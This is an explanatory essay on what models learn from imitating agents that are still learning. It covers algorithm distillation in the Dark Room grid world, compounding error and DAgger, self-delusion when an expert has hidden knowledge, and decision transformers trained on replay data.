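# What models inherit from training on traces of agents that are still learning

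## What does it mean to imitate an agent that is still learning?

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a model learns a skill from records of another agent performing it, usually one that is good at the task. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, defines it as observing and copying "proficient agents", collectively called the expert. But many records come from agents that are not yet proficient: the full training run of a game-playing program, a pupil's successive drafts of a first computer program, or a search with its dead ends left in. A model can train on these too, but it is less obvious what it learns from them, because they contain bad performance, good performance and the progress from one to the other.

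### Dark Room and the basic terms

The vocabulary is easiest to learn in a toy world called Dark Room. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used it to train models on the records of learners, and later experiments have continued to use it.

The room is a 9×9 grid. An agent starts on the centre square and at each step can move one square left, right, up or down, or stay put. It sees only its own coordinates. One square is the goal, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends there and 0 for every other step. The goal is unmarked, so the agent can find it only by landing on it. After 20 steps the attempt ends and the agent returns to the centre, while the goal stays where it was.

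The 1s and 0s are rewards, and each 20-step attempt is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. (Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but a plain sum is enough for Dark Room.) A policy is a rule that turns what the agent observes into probabilities over its actions. "Always step right" and "walk to the goal and stay there" are both policies. An agent can get from a policy like the first to one like the second through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which it acts, collects rewards, and adjusts its policy to increase the return.

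Here are six invented episodes, three from a learner and three from an expert who knows the goal. Coordinates run from 0 to 8, the centre is (4,4) and the goal is at (6,5), two squares right and one up. L, R, U and D are steps left, right, up and down, and S means staying put.

| Episode | Actions | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Learner, early | L L U D L U U R D D D R S L U R R D D R | 0 |
| Learner, middle | U U R R D R D L U S L L D R R U S S D S | 6 |
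| Learner, late | U R D R U, then S 15 times | 16 |
| Expert | R R U, then S 17 times | 18 |
| Expert | R U R, then S 17 times | 18 |
| Expert | U R R, then S 17 times | 18 |

In the early episode, the learner never reaches the goal. In the middle episode, it reaches the goal at step 5, leaves, returns, and leaves again. In the late episode, it takes one wrong turn, then reaches the goal and stays there. Real traces are far longer. For one experiment in a related environment with a hidden key and a hidden door, Laskin and colleagues ran the learner for 2,000 episodes on each task.

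The simplest way to imitate either agent is behavioural cloning, which means training a model to predict the action the demonstrator took, given what came before it. In symbols, training makes

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)$$

as small as possible, where $a_t$ is the demonstrator's action at step $t$, $c_t$ is whatever the model sees beforehand, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model's policy, with $\theta$ standing for its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents this as ordinary supervised learning on pairs of situation and action, resting on the assumption that the expert acts optimally, so that the demonstration gives the right answer for each situation. In the learner's rows that assumption is plainly false. The opening L of the early episode is not the right answer to anything.

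The formula works regardless, but what a clone of the learner picks up depends on how much $c_t$ contains. If $c_t$ contains only the current square, the clone learns a blend of the clumsy moves and the good ones. If it also includes earlier episodes, the best prediction for the start of a new episode depends on how the earlier ones went. A model's context window is the stretch of past input it can take into account in one prediction. Most of the models in this literature are transformers, the type of network behind present language models, and a longer window requires them to do a good deal more computation.

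Improvement can therefore happen in two places. In-weights learning changes the weights, which is how the learner in the table would normally get better. In-context improvement leaves the weights unchanged, and the model gets better over repeated attempts because its context fills with information about the task. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it in roughly this way. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) adds that conditioning on a prompt is not enough, because the context must also contain evidence the model can use to make its later decisions suit the task better.

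### Four kinds of training data

Expert demonstrations are traces of an agent that already performs well and has stopped improving, as in the bottom half of the table. D4RL, a standard collection of logged reinforcement-learning data, includes expert datasets, which *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes as coming from a fully converged agent.

D4RL also has "replay" sets, which hold everything an agent did during training, as it went from acting at random to medium or full competence. These sets record the agent's learning, but a training procedure that draws single steps at random, or windows much shorter than an episode, gives the model no information about the order of the attempts. The result is this second sort of data, attempts of every skill level with their order lost. Decision transformers, which predict actions given a target for the reward still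 to be collected, have typically trained on such data.

When kept in order, the rows form a learning history, a trace that runs across many attempts at one task while the agent improves. Algorithm distillation is behavioural cloning on learning histories, with a context long enough to show improvement between attempts. The reinforcement-learning method that produced the histories is called the source algorithm.

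Human revision traces are messier. *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces* (Ross, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) uses traces from 2015 to 2024 from Pencil Code, a free website where students learn to program. A student assigned to draw a snowman might get a single circle working, try to stack several, run the program, find the circles in the wrong places, work out how coordinates behave, and finally add colours. The trace keeps each version that the student ran, in order, with timestamps. It therefore includes detours that the finished program doesn't show. Ross and colleagues measure these with goal backtracking, the share of edits that take the program further from its final form. The big difference from Dark Room is that nobody scores the drafts, so although the student saw a botched snowman on the screen and reacted to it, the trace doesn't include a score for that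 draft.

A learner's trace misleads anyone who reads it as an expert's. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film-recommendation system watching a user who is still finding out which films they like. The user samples several genres before settling on thrillers, and a system that assumes near-optimal choices will mistake the sampling for taste. The paper studies the reverse of imitation, in which an observer sees the learner's actions but not the rewards and tries to infer what the learner is after, but its results also limit what actions alone can reveal. It considers a "no-regret" learner, one whose average shortfall against the best fixed choice shrinks to zero over time. Guessing that the learner's latest action is the best one works well in the long run. Recovering the full set of rewards is impossible in general,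 because for any method of guessing there is some no-regret learner on which the error never shrinks to zero. The film user's trace can therefore show that they like thrillers best, but it may not show by how much.

An observer who can see the learner's successive policies has more information. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) uses these policies to estimate the reward that would explain each change from one to the next. Shuffling the policies would destroy the information this method needs, because it lies in those changes.

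### What a model might inherit

Three candidates recur: exploration habits, error correction and reward sensitivity. Exploration habits are a tendency to choose actions for what they may reveal, even when this means less immediate reward. It is debatable whether the learner's early episode counts as exploration, since an untrained network wanders only because it hasn't yet learned to do anything else. But a model that copies the wandering will find goals that a model that heads straight for the wrong square will miss. Error correction appears in the learner's late episode, which contains a wrong turn and a recovery, and a Pencil Code trace may contain dozens of each. Reward sensitivity is how much a model changes its behaviour when the rewards it sees change.

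These can occur separately. A model could explore like a beginner regardless of what it finds. It could also fix the kind of bug that students fix because it has seen the fixed version many times, even if its training data contains no rewards.

### Copying the behaviour and acquiring the rule

All three could be surface habits, or they could be parts of the rule by which the learner turned experience into better behaviour. Laskin and colleagues wanted to capture that rule. They define an algorithm as a policy whose input is a history long enough to span the learner's updates, and conjecture that behavioural cloning can train a network to implement any such algorithm. Because the learner keeps improving, a model that predicts its next action accurately has to infer both how good the learner is now and how much it is about to improve.

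Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive what a perfect predictor would do. Write $x_t$ for the history so far and $M$ for a task (in Dark Room, a goal square). The ideal imitator's policy is

$$\pi^*(a_t \mid x_t) = \sum_M P(M \mid x_t)\, P(a_t \mid x_t, M).$$

The imitating model averages the source algorithm's behavior over the possible tasks, weighting each task by how well it fits the history. If the source algorithm acts on its history alone, its behavior given that history is the same for every task, so with the complete history in context, the average is the source algorithm's own behavior. Inferring the task therefore matters only when the context window has cut off the early episodes, which in practice it usually has.

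Either way, a perfect copy of the behaviour would include the rule, at least for histories like those in training. The distinction matters for imperfect models and for tasks outside the training range. Several mechanisms inside a network could produce much the same rising curve.

Sam Marks, in *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, describes a simple strategy in which the model goes to the agent's final position in any episode in the context that ended in reward, and otherwise moves more or less at random. This is enough for Dark Room, where one lucky episode reveals the goal for all later episodes, and the return jumps as if the model had been learning. Marks suspects that the trained models do roughly this, with corrections such as playing worse when the context looks like early training. He also objects to calling the 81 goal squares 81 tasks, which seems right.

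Still, the heuristic uses reward to change behaviour, so it counts as a learning rule, though a very narrow one. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) draw a finer distinction between three kinds of model. A model that has memorised its tasks does well on them immediately and does not improve with further examples. One that identifies tasks improves as examples come in, but only on tasks very like those in training. A general-purpose learning algorithm improves on significantly different tasks as well. They produced all three in image classification, generating new tasks by scrambling the pixels and permuting the labels, and the general-purpose kind appeared only with at least 8,192 training tasks. That threshold does not carry over to grid worlds, but Dark Room has far fewer tasks. Ma and colleagues split its 81 goals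 nine to one, which leaves about eight for testing, all in the same room.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, doubts that imitation can produce the general kind at all when the learning is long and deep. He distinguishes the learning algorithm that trains the imitator from the one the imitator is supposed to copy. The imitator's weights are fixed once training ends, yet it must reproduce what the original learner did by changing its weights over perhaps millions of steps. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, but cannot imitate the learning during that month, or at least not in a way that would carry over to years spent building a field that is absent from the training data.

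### Observations that separate the two

Laskin and colleagues ran a check in Dark Room that is more informative than a rising return. They filled a model's context with episodes from a policy somewhere between near-random and near-expert, taken from the source algorithm's history on held-out tasks, and then let the model continue playing. A model trained only on expert demonstrations improved slightly and then stayed at about the level of the policy in its context. The model trained on learning histories kept improving until it was close to optimal, and got there faster when the starting policy was better. This rules out the possibility that it was simply continuing the behaviour in its context. It does not rule out Marks's heuristic, because a single episode that ends on the goal is enough to reveal the goal.

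Another approach is to change the rewards. In the learner's early episode from the table, it passes through square (2,4) four times and earns nothing. We could change those four 0s to 1s and leave every action as it is. A model that responds to reward should then begin the next episode with two steps to the left. There is no reason to expect this from a model that has only learned how beginners move, or how their movements become tidier over time. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) did essentially this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, using ordinary language models on programming and science tasks. They kept the past attempts fixed and inverted, randomised or deleted the scores. Having past attempts in the context improved the models' performance, but altering the scores hardly affected it. None of those models had been trained specifically on learning histories, so the result is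 weak evidence about algorithm distillation, but the same method can be applied there directly.

A model that followed Marks's heuristic literally would ignore the change, because the tampered episode does not end on a rewarded square. But a model that followed a slightly looser version, going to any square where it had received a reward, would pass the tampering test by walking straight to (2,4). To detect the looser heuristic, a test has to change more about the task than the position of the goal. Marks says he would be convinced by a model trained on Dark Room that learns, in context, to collect keys and unlock boxes. A model following the looser heuristic would find the key once, return to it in every later episode, and never look for the box.

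## What does a model miss when it sees only experts?

Most imitation learning uses only expert demonstrations. In the Dark Room table, the three expert episodes pass through only six of the 81 squares, because the expert can already find the goal and doesn't need to explore. A clone trained on them has no data on the other 75, so if it slips left from the centre to (3,4), it has to guess what to do next. In its middle episode, the learner steps off the goal to (7,5), drifts down to (7,4), and gets back by going left and then up, so its clone has at least one example of returning from the far side of the goal.

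More varied demonstrations can fill this gap in coverage. Another problem arises when the expert knows something the trace doesn't record. More demonstrations of the same kind don't solve it, because the model learns to treat the expert's choices as clues to the missing information, and then treats its own guesses as clues too.

### How one mistake leads to others

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the coverage gap can get. Suppose an episode lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the clone disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the steps along the expert's own path. Until its first disagreement, the clone follows that path too. The chance of at least one disagreement in an episode is therefore at most $T\varepsilon$, the sum of the chances at each step. After that, the clone may be somewhere the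 demonstrations never went, and at worst every remaining step goes wrong, which costs at most $T$. Multiplying the two gives

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\hat\pi$ is the clone. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound allows an extra cost of 0.4 in a 20-step episode and 40 in a 200-step one. Some tasks really do behave this badly. On a narrow bridge, for example, a robot that falls off can't climb back, and every later step is wasted.

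The obvious fix is to train the clone on the states it reaches by itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a procedure for this called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). An ordinary clone acts first, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. A new clone then trains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats. The expert never has to make mistakes for the data to include them, because the clone makes many of its own.

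The guarantee depends on $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the clone controls the first part of an episode and the expert controls the rest, moving the handover one step later adds cost only when the two disagree at that step, and then at most $u$. It takes $T$ such moves to give the clone the whole episode, so the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate on the clone's own states. In Dark Room $u$ is 2, because a step in the wrong direction delays arrival by two steps. On the bridge $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger gives no improvement.

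DAgger also gives the clone more labels, which might instead explain its success. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) tests the two explanations separately. With 26,373 labels from the teacher's path, a system for retrieving objects from clutter succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes. With the same number of labels on states that the student reached, it succeeded in 87.8%. Quadrupling the labels from the teacher's path raised success to only 78.8%, so coverage accounts for most of the gain.

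DAgger doesn't fix failures that have another cause. In *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026), two animal-tracking tasks stayed at 0% accuracy after DAgger, and the model placed no markers in 60 attempts. The paper's explanation is that the tasks are difficult. That is plausible, although 50 corrected examples per task is a small trial.

### When errors do not compound

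For more than a decade the usual reading was that plain cloning scales badly and that long tasks need an expert on call. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this was too pessimistic. Ross and Bagnell's argument starts from an average error per step and multiplies it by $T$ to get the chance of any mistake in an episode. But the usual cloning loss, summed over an episode, is the negative log-probability of the expert's whole sequence of actions. Minimising it fits entire episodes, and this lets Foster and colleagues bound the chance of ever leaving the expert's path directly. For a deterministic expert, one that always does the same thing in the same state, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

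$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $J$ is the expected return instead of the cost, $R$ is the largest return possible in an episode, $n$ is the number of expert episodes, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network can represent. The episode length $T$ no longer appears explicitly. If only success at the end earns a reward, $R$ is 1 and longer episodes are no harder. If every step can earn a reward, as in Dark Room, $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$, not $T^2$. Without further assumptions about the set of policies, even an algorithm that can query the expert cannot improve on this.

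Their experimental results are mostly consistent with this. They cloned experts at a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, rescaling rewards so that episodes of different lengths were comparable. The shortfall stayed flat or fell slightly as episodes got longer. The shortfall did grow with length in a task where the model has to close a string of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert needing a more complex network for longer strings.

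The theorem assumes that the network can represent the expert exactly and that one set of weights serves every step. The second assumption holds for almost any modern model. The first is strong, and it held in the experiments by design, because the imitator had the same architecture as the expert. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when the first assumption fails, for example when a small model copies a large one or when the expert sees more than the imitator. Errors can then grow with the length of the sequence again, even if the network could in principle represent a good approximation. No training loss that is a sum over tokens avoids this entirely. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) similarly found that in tasks where the imitator sees only part of the situation, cloning got markedly worse with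 longer episodes and DAgger less so.

Robots have a further problem because their actions are continuous. A clone will never choose exactly the same torque as the expert, though it could choose exactly the same button. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a smooth, deterministic clone's errors can exceed its training error by a factor that grows exponentially with episode length. This holds even in systems where disturbances die out if left alone. Their proof uses two systems that look alike in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. A clone that imitates the expert closely must destabilise one of them, although doing nothing would have been safe in both.

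They also show that sufficiently spread-out demonstrations avoid the problem, and that predicting several actions at once and carrying them out without new observations in between helps. Roboticists call this action chunking. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both remedies. Chunking works best where small errors fade by themselves, and *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) found few states where they clearly did. It recommends training recovery explicitly, using deliberate deviations, because standard imitation doesn't reliably produce it.

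Compounding error is a real danger for robots and mismatched imitators, but much less of one for a network that chooses among discrete actions and can represent its expert. Foster and colleagues also describe a problem that isn't caused by episode length. In their example, one state reveals which of two policies the expert is following, but the expert never visits it because it doesn't need that information. Cloning and DAgger learn nothing from that state because neither deliberately visits it. An algorithm that does can identify the expert's policy almost immediately.

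### The expert knows something the model does not

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, reduce the hidden-knowledge problem to two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the one with the prize. A model trained on records of these choices, without access to what the expert knew, correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that an opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it opens a box at random and predicts with complete certainty that it will find the prize. It wrongly treats its own choice as strong evidence of where the prize is, as the expert's choice was, because nothing in its training distinguishes the two. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

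Bayes' rule shows where the error enters. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ an action and $o$ the feedback. The imitator's belief after one step is

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ is the chance that the informed expert would have chosen $a$ if $\theta$ were true. It belongs in the formula when the expert acted, but should be left out when the model acted. The model chose without knowing $\theta$, so its action counts as an intervention in the causal inference sense.

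This factor can outweigh the feedback. Ortega and colleagues simulate a five-armed bandit, which is a row of five slot machines with unknown payouts. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the rest with probability 0.25. If the imitator pulls arm 3 and gets nothing, the odds that arm 3 is the best, rather than any given other arm, should fall to a third. But the imitator also treats its own pull as the expert's, which multiplies those odds by six, so each failed pull doubles them. In one of their sample runs, the best arm was arm 1, but the model tried arm 3, then arm 4, and then pulled arm 3 for the remaining 18 rounds, winning 5 times in 20. When they removed the faulty factor, all three sample runs explored for a while and ended up mostly on the best arm.

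*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) calls the resulting habit latching. In some versions of a similar bandit, the imitator still chose correctly only one time in five after 2,000 steps, the same rate as chance. A small change in the noise was enough to change complete success into complete failure. Cloning worked in more settings when the expert made more mistakes, which fits the arithmetic above, because a less accurate expert's choices are weaker evidence and so the factor of six shrinks.

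They also gave clones a longer memory in a task where a simulated cheetah had to run at a speed that only the expert could see. This made the clones worse on average, since they had more of their own actions to misread. DAgger didn't have this problem, because the expert comments on histories that the model itself produced. Recorded demonstrations can't provide that feedback, and Ortega and colleagues point out that even a dataset containing every possible sequence wouldn't be enough without assumptions about what is hidden. The problem fades if the observations soon reveal the hidden fact.

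A related failure occurs in language models. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solve mathematics problems with and without the solution in view. The model used words such as "wait" or "maybe" about 9 times per answer with the solution and about 180 times without it. They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of one kind or the other. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 54.8% to 20.2% after training on answers written with the solution in view, but only to 51.0% after training on those written without it. The model had learned to write with a confidence that made sense only when the solution was in view. The answers written with the solution were also about six times shorter, so some of the damage may come from learning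 to write shorter answers.

### Two doors, ten rounds

A prize lies behind one of two doors and stays there for ten rounds. In each round the player opens a door, and wins if the prize is behind it. An expert who knows the right door wins ten times. A model that copies this expert sees only traces in which the player opens the same door ten times running. It has to guess in the first round, and if it then persists with its guess, it wins either every round or none:

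$$\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = 5.$$

Now take a learner who starts with no idea, stays with a door that wins and switches after a miss. A model that copies this learner loses at most the first round:

$$\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times 9 = 9.5.$$

The learner wins half a prize less than the expert, but a model trained to copy the learner wins 4.5 prizes more than one trained to copy the expert.

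This example assumes that the model keeps choosing the same door after a miss. The expert's traces contain no misses, so they don't show what to do after one, and a network might happen to switch. If the expert slipped once in a hundred rounds, a large enough dataset would show misses followed by a change of door, and an accurate model would learn to switch. Latching here therefore depends on both missing coverage and hidden knowledge. With unreliable feedback, as in the bandit, the model can latch even when its data covers every situation.

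### Why a learner's actions are safer to copy

The learner in the door game acts only on what has happened so far, so given the same history, it would do the same thing whichever door hid the prize. The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ therefore has the same value for every $\theta$ and cancels, and it no longer matters whether the learner or the model chose the earlier actions. For the same reason, the average over tasks in the formula from Ma and colleagues reduces to the source algorithm when the whole history is available.

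Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, prove more generally that, with enough capacity and data, a transformer learns the demonstrator's average behaviour given the visible history. If the demonstrator knows the environment, the model averages over all the environments it can't tell apart. This averaging can be harmless, as in the decision-pretrained transformer, which the paper also analyses. That model trains on histories from an agent without inside knowledge, labelled with an informed expert's best action. Because the actions in the context leak nothing about the environment, the model can safely learn from the expert's labels.

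The cancellation fails when the learner has private knowledge. Suppose the feedback in the door game is wrong a quarter of the time, and the learner starts with a tip that is right nine times in ten. It opens the recommended door and sees a miss. The tip favoured that door by 9 to 1 and the miss counts 3 to 1 against it, so the door is still a 3-to-1 favourite and the learner rightly stays. The copy, which has no tip, opens a door at random, sees a miss and also stays, although the odds are now 3 to 1 against that door. Human learners get many such tips. A student writing a program may have a teacher nearby or an example on paper, neither of which appears in the trace.

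A short context window has the same effect. A Dark Room learner in its thousandth episode walks to the goal because of what it learned in episodes the model can no longer see, so to the model it looks like an expert that already knew where the goal was. Rewards in the episodes still in context will often reveal the goal, which reduces the problem in a room this simple.

### The case for experts

Beginners are still not better teachers than experts in general, because a learner's trace contains a solution only if the learner found one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that robots trained to imitate human demonstrations have solved tasks that the competing reinforcement-learning methods could not. People can also demonstrate things that are hard to write down as a reward, such as how firmly to hold a wet cup.

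Expert data also takes fewer episodes to learn from. In Foster and colleagues' bounds, halving the shortfall takes about twice as many episodes from a deterministic expert, but up to four times as many from one that acts partly at random. Mistakes in the data can raise the number much further if the aim is to match the expert without its mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert whose action is replaced by noise with probability $\eta$ at each step. For episodes of $T$ steps, the number of recorded episodes that cloning needs grows roughly as $(1-\eta)^{-T}$. With one noisy step in ten, that is a factor of about 8 over 20 steps and more than a billion over 200. If the model can query the same noisy expert on the states the model itself reaches, the number grows only polynomially in $T$. A learner's early episodes are far noisier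 than one step in ten, but the theorem assumes a constant noise rate. A learner's noise rate falls as it improves, and a model that sees the episodes in order can use that.

Experts can also supply some of the missing coverage. If someone pushes an expert off course during a demonstration, the trace will include recoveries without a beginner's other habits. Retry data similarly gives a language model a mistake together with its correction. A forced move is also weaker evidence of what the expert knew, so the disturbance should reduce latching too.

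Habits do transfer. If a visible mark shows where the prize is in the example of the doors with reliable feedback, a copy of the expert follows the mark and wins all ten rounds. A copy of the switching learner, who never looked at the mark, ignores it too and averages 9.5. If that learner also kept trying the other door one round in ten, long after finding the prize, a faithful copy would do the same and average 8.6.

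## What does a model learn from attempts of every skill level with their order lost?

A model trained simply to imitate a replay record copies the agent's clumsy early attempts along with its skilled late ones. One way to do better is to label every attempt with its score, train the model to predict actions given the label, and then request a high score. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) built the best-known model of this kind in *Decision Transformer*. It often plays much better than the average of its data, although its training never shows an agent improving. It is therefore a useful baseline for models trained on whole learning histories. If such a model does nothing that a decision transformer can't, there is no reason to credit the histories.

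### Requesting a score

The method starts by relabelling the record. For each step of an episode it computes the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end:

$$\hat R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}.$$

The episode then becomes the sequence $\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \dots$, where $s_t$ is the state the agent observes and $a_t$ is its action. The learner's middle episode in Dark Room scored 6. Its return-to-go is 6 for the first five steps because the learner earns no reward before step 5, when it first lands on the goal. The return-to-go is 5 at step 6 and 0 for the last two steps.

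Training is ordinary behavioural cloning on these sequences, with the network predicting each action from the labels, states and actions before it. The labels let it distinguish good moves from bad ones. At step 6 of the middle episode, the learner is on the goal with a return-to-go of 5, and steps off. At step 6 of the late episode, it is on the same square with a return-to-go of 15, and stays. A clone given only the square and the step number would step off half the time and stay half the time, but a decision transformer can do either, depending on the label.

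At test time the episode hasn't happened yet, so the user has to supply the first label. If the user requests 16, the model receives that number and the centre square, and predicts an action. The environment returns a new square and a reward, and the surrounding program subtracts the reward from the target before the next step. The target stays at 16 until the agent earns its first reward, then drops by one for every step on the goal. The model doesn't do this subtraction itself, so its success is only weak evidence of how it would respond to rewards already received.

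Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write down what a perfect network would learn from unlimited data:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}.$$

Here $g$ is the requested return and $\beta(a \mid s)$ is how often the recorded agent took action $a$ in state $s$. The fraction compares how often $g$ followed that action in that state with how often it followed that state overall. The resulting policy copies the recorded behaviour but gives more weight to actions that tended to come before the requested return. The formula does not depend on the order of the attempts.

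### A window of two seconds

Some of the original data did come from an agent that was still learning. For their experiments on Atari video games, Chen and colleagues sampled 500,000 (1%) of the 50 million steps that a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard reinforcement-learning agent, took during training. But the model's context was only 30 steps long, or 50 for Pong, which is two or three seconds of play at the typical Atari rate of about 15 actions a second. That is far too short to show that the agent had improved since an earlier game.

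Even this short context helped a lot. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 100, cutting the context to a single step lowered the score from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent moves help the network identify which of the agent's successive policies produced them. If they are right, the model estimates how skilled the player is now, but it can't tell from two seconds of play how the player is about to change.

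A decision transformer begins each episode with the same target and an empty context, so unlike a model trained by algorithm distillation, it cannot improve from one attempt to the next.

### Is it more than cloning the best attempts?

If the labels mainly separate good attempts from bad ones, discarding the bad ones and cloning the rest should work about as well as training on all of them with labels. Chen and colleagues tested this on D4RL's medium-replay sets, which contain an agent's attempts to control simulated robots. The agent's training stopped when it reached about a third of an expert's score of 100.

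| Task | Decision transformer | Clone of all data | Clone of best 40% | Clone of best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 36.6 | 4.3 | 41.1 | 40.8 |
| Hopper | 82.7 | 27.6 | 31.0 | 70.6 |
| Walker | 66.6 | 36.9 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| Reacher | 18.0 | 5.4 | 10.7 | 33.1 |

The decision transformer easily beats a clone trained on all the data, but a clone trained on only the best 10% beats it on three of the four tasks. The full-data clone's score of 4.3 on HalfCheetah is also probably unreliable. Adding the worst 60% of the data lowered the Hopper clone's score by only about three points, so the HalfCheetah clone's fall from 41.1 to 4.3 suggests a poorly tuned baseline.

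The result was different on Atari, where data were scarce. In Breakout, cloning the best 10% scored 28.5 and cloning everything scored 138.9, against 267.5 for the decision transformer. Chen and colleagues explain that even bad games help the network generalise, so discarding 90% of a small dataset hurts performance. Their comparison also gives the filtered clone an advantage, because finding its best cut-off requires trying several in the environment, but the decision transformer's target has to be chosen the same way.

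Selection by score works even when the agent that produced the data never improves. In another of their tasks, an agent passes through a room with a key, an empty room and a room with a door, and reaching the door earns a reward only if the agent picked up the key. Trained on 10,000 episodes of random actions, about 3% of which succeeded, the decision transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time. A model trained to imitate only the successful episodes succeeded 95.1% of the time, and one trained to imitate all the episodes succeeded 1.6% of the time.

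The transformer isn't essential either. *RVS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) gave a plain two-layer network the current state and either a desired reward or a goal to reach. When its size was carefully tuned, the network matched transformer sequence models on a wide range of tasks, although it did comparatively badly on data from random policies. Where it matched them, most of the benefit comes from the reward or goal label, and the history adds little.

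*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that, for tasks that end in either success or failure, exact imitation of the successful attempts never lowers the success rate. The gain can still be tiny. Suppose one slot machine pays out 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the record contains equal numbers of pulls on each. Among the winning pulls, 50.5% were on the better machine, so the imitator chooses it 50.5% of the time. Its success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%, whereas always choosing the better machine would give 50.5%.

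Russo proves a general rule behind this example. At any state, the relative gain from following the new policy for one step is

$$\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of success rates across actions}}{\text{average success rate}}\right)^2,$$

where each action counts as often as the recorded agent took it. For the two machines this is $(0.005/0.5)^2 = 0.0001$. If the recorded agent always does the same thing in a given state, the gain is zero. That favours a learner's record over an expert's for this method, because a learner tries more things, some of which work much better than others.

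### Forty-one games and every stage of training

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, tried the idea on a much larger record of agents learning. For each of 41 Atari games, they took two DQN training runs, with 50 checkpoints (saved versions of the agent) per run and a million steps of play from each checkpoint. They used all 4.1 billion steps, from beginner to expert play, without filtering. A single network with 200 million weights learned all the games.

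No single target suits 41 games with different scoring, so the network also learned to predict the return-to-go from what was on the screen. Left alone, it would predict typical returns and play typically. To get expert play, Lee and colleagues used Bayes' rule to tilt those predictions upwards:

$$P(R \mid \text{expert}, \dots) \propto P_\theta(R \mid \dots)\, \exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right).$$

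The first factor is the network's own prediction, which keeps the target plausible. The second is an assumed measure of how likely a return is to come from an expert. With $\kappa = 10$ and returns from −20 to 100, each extra 12 points multiplies a target's weight by $e$, about 2.7. At every step the program draws a target from this distribution and the network chooses an action to match it, so nobody has to pick a starting target or subtract rewards from it.

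The model reached 126% of human performance across the 41 games, compared with 101% for its training data, and beat a plain clone in 31 games. Lee and colleagues could evaluate only one training run of each model because of the cost of training, so small differences between models don't mean much.

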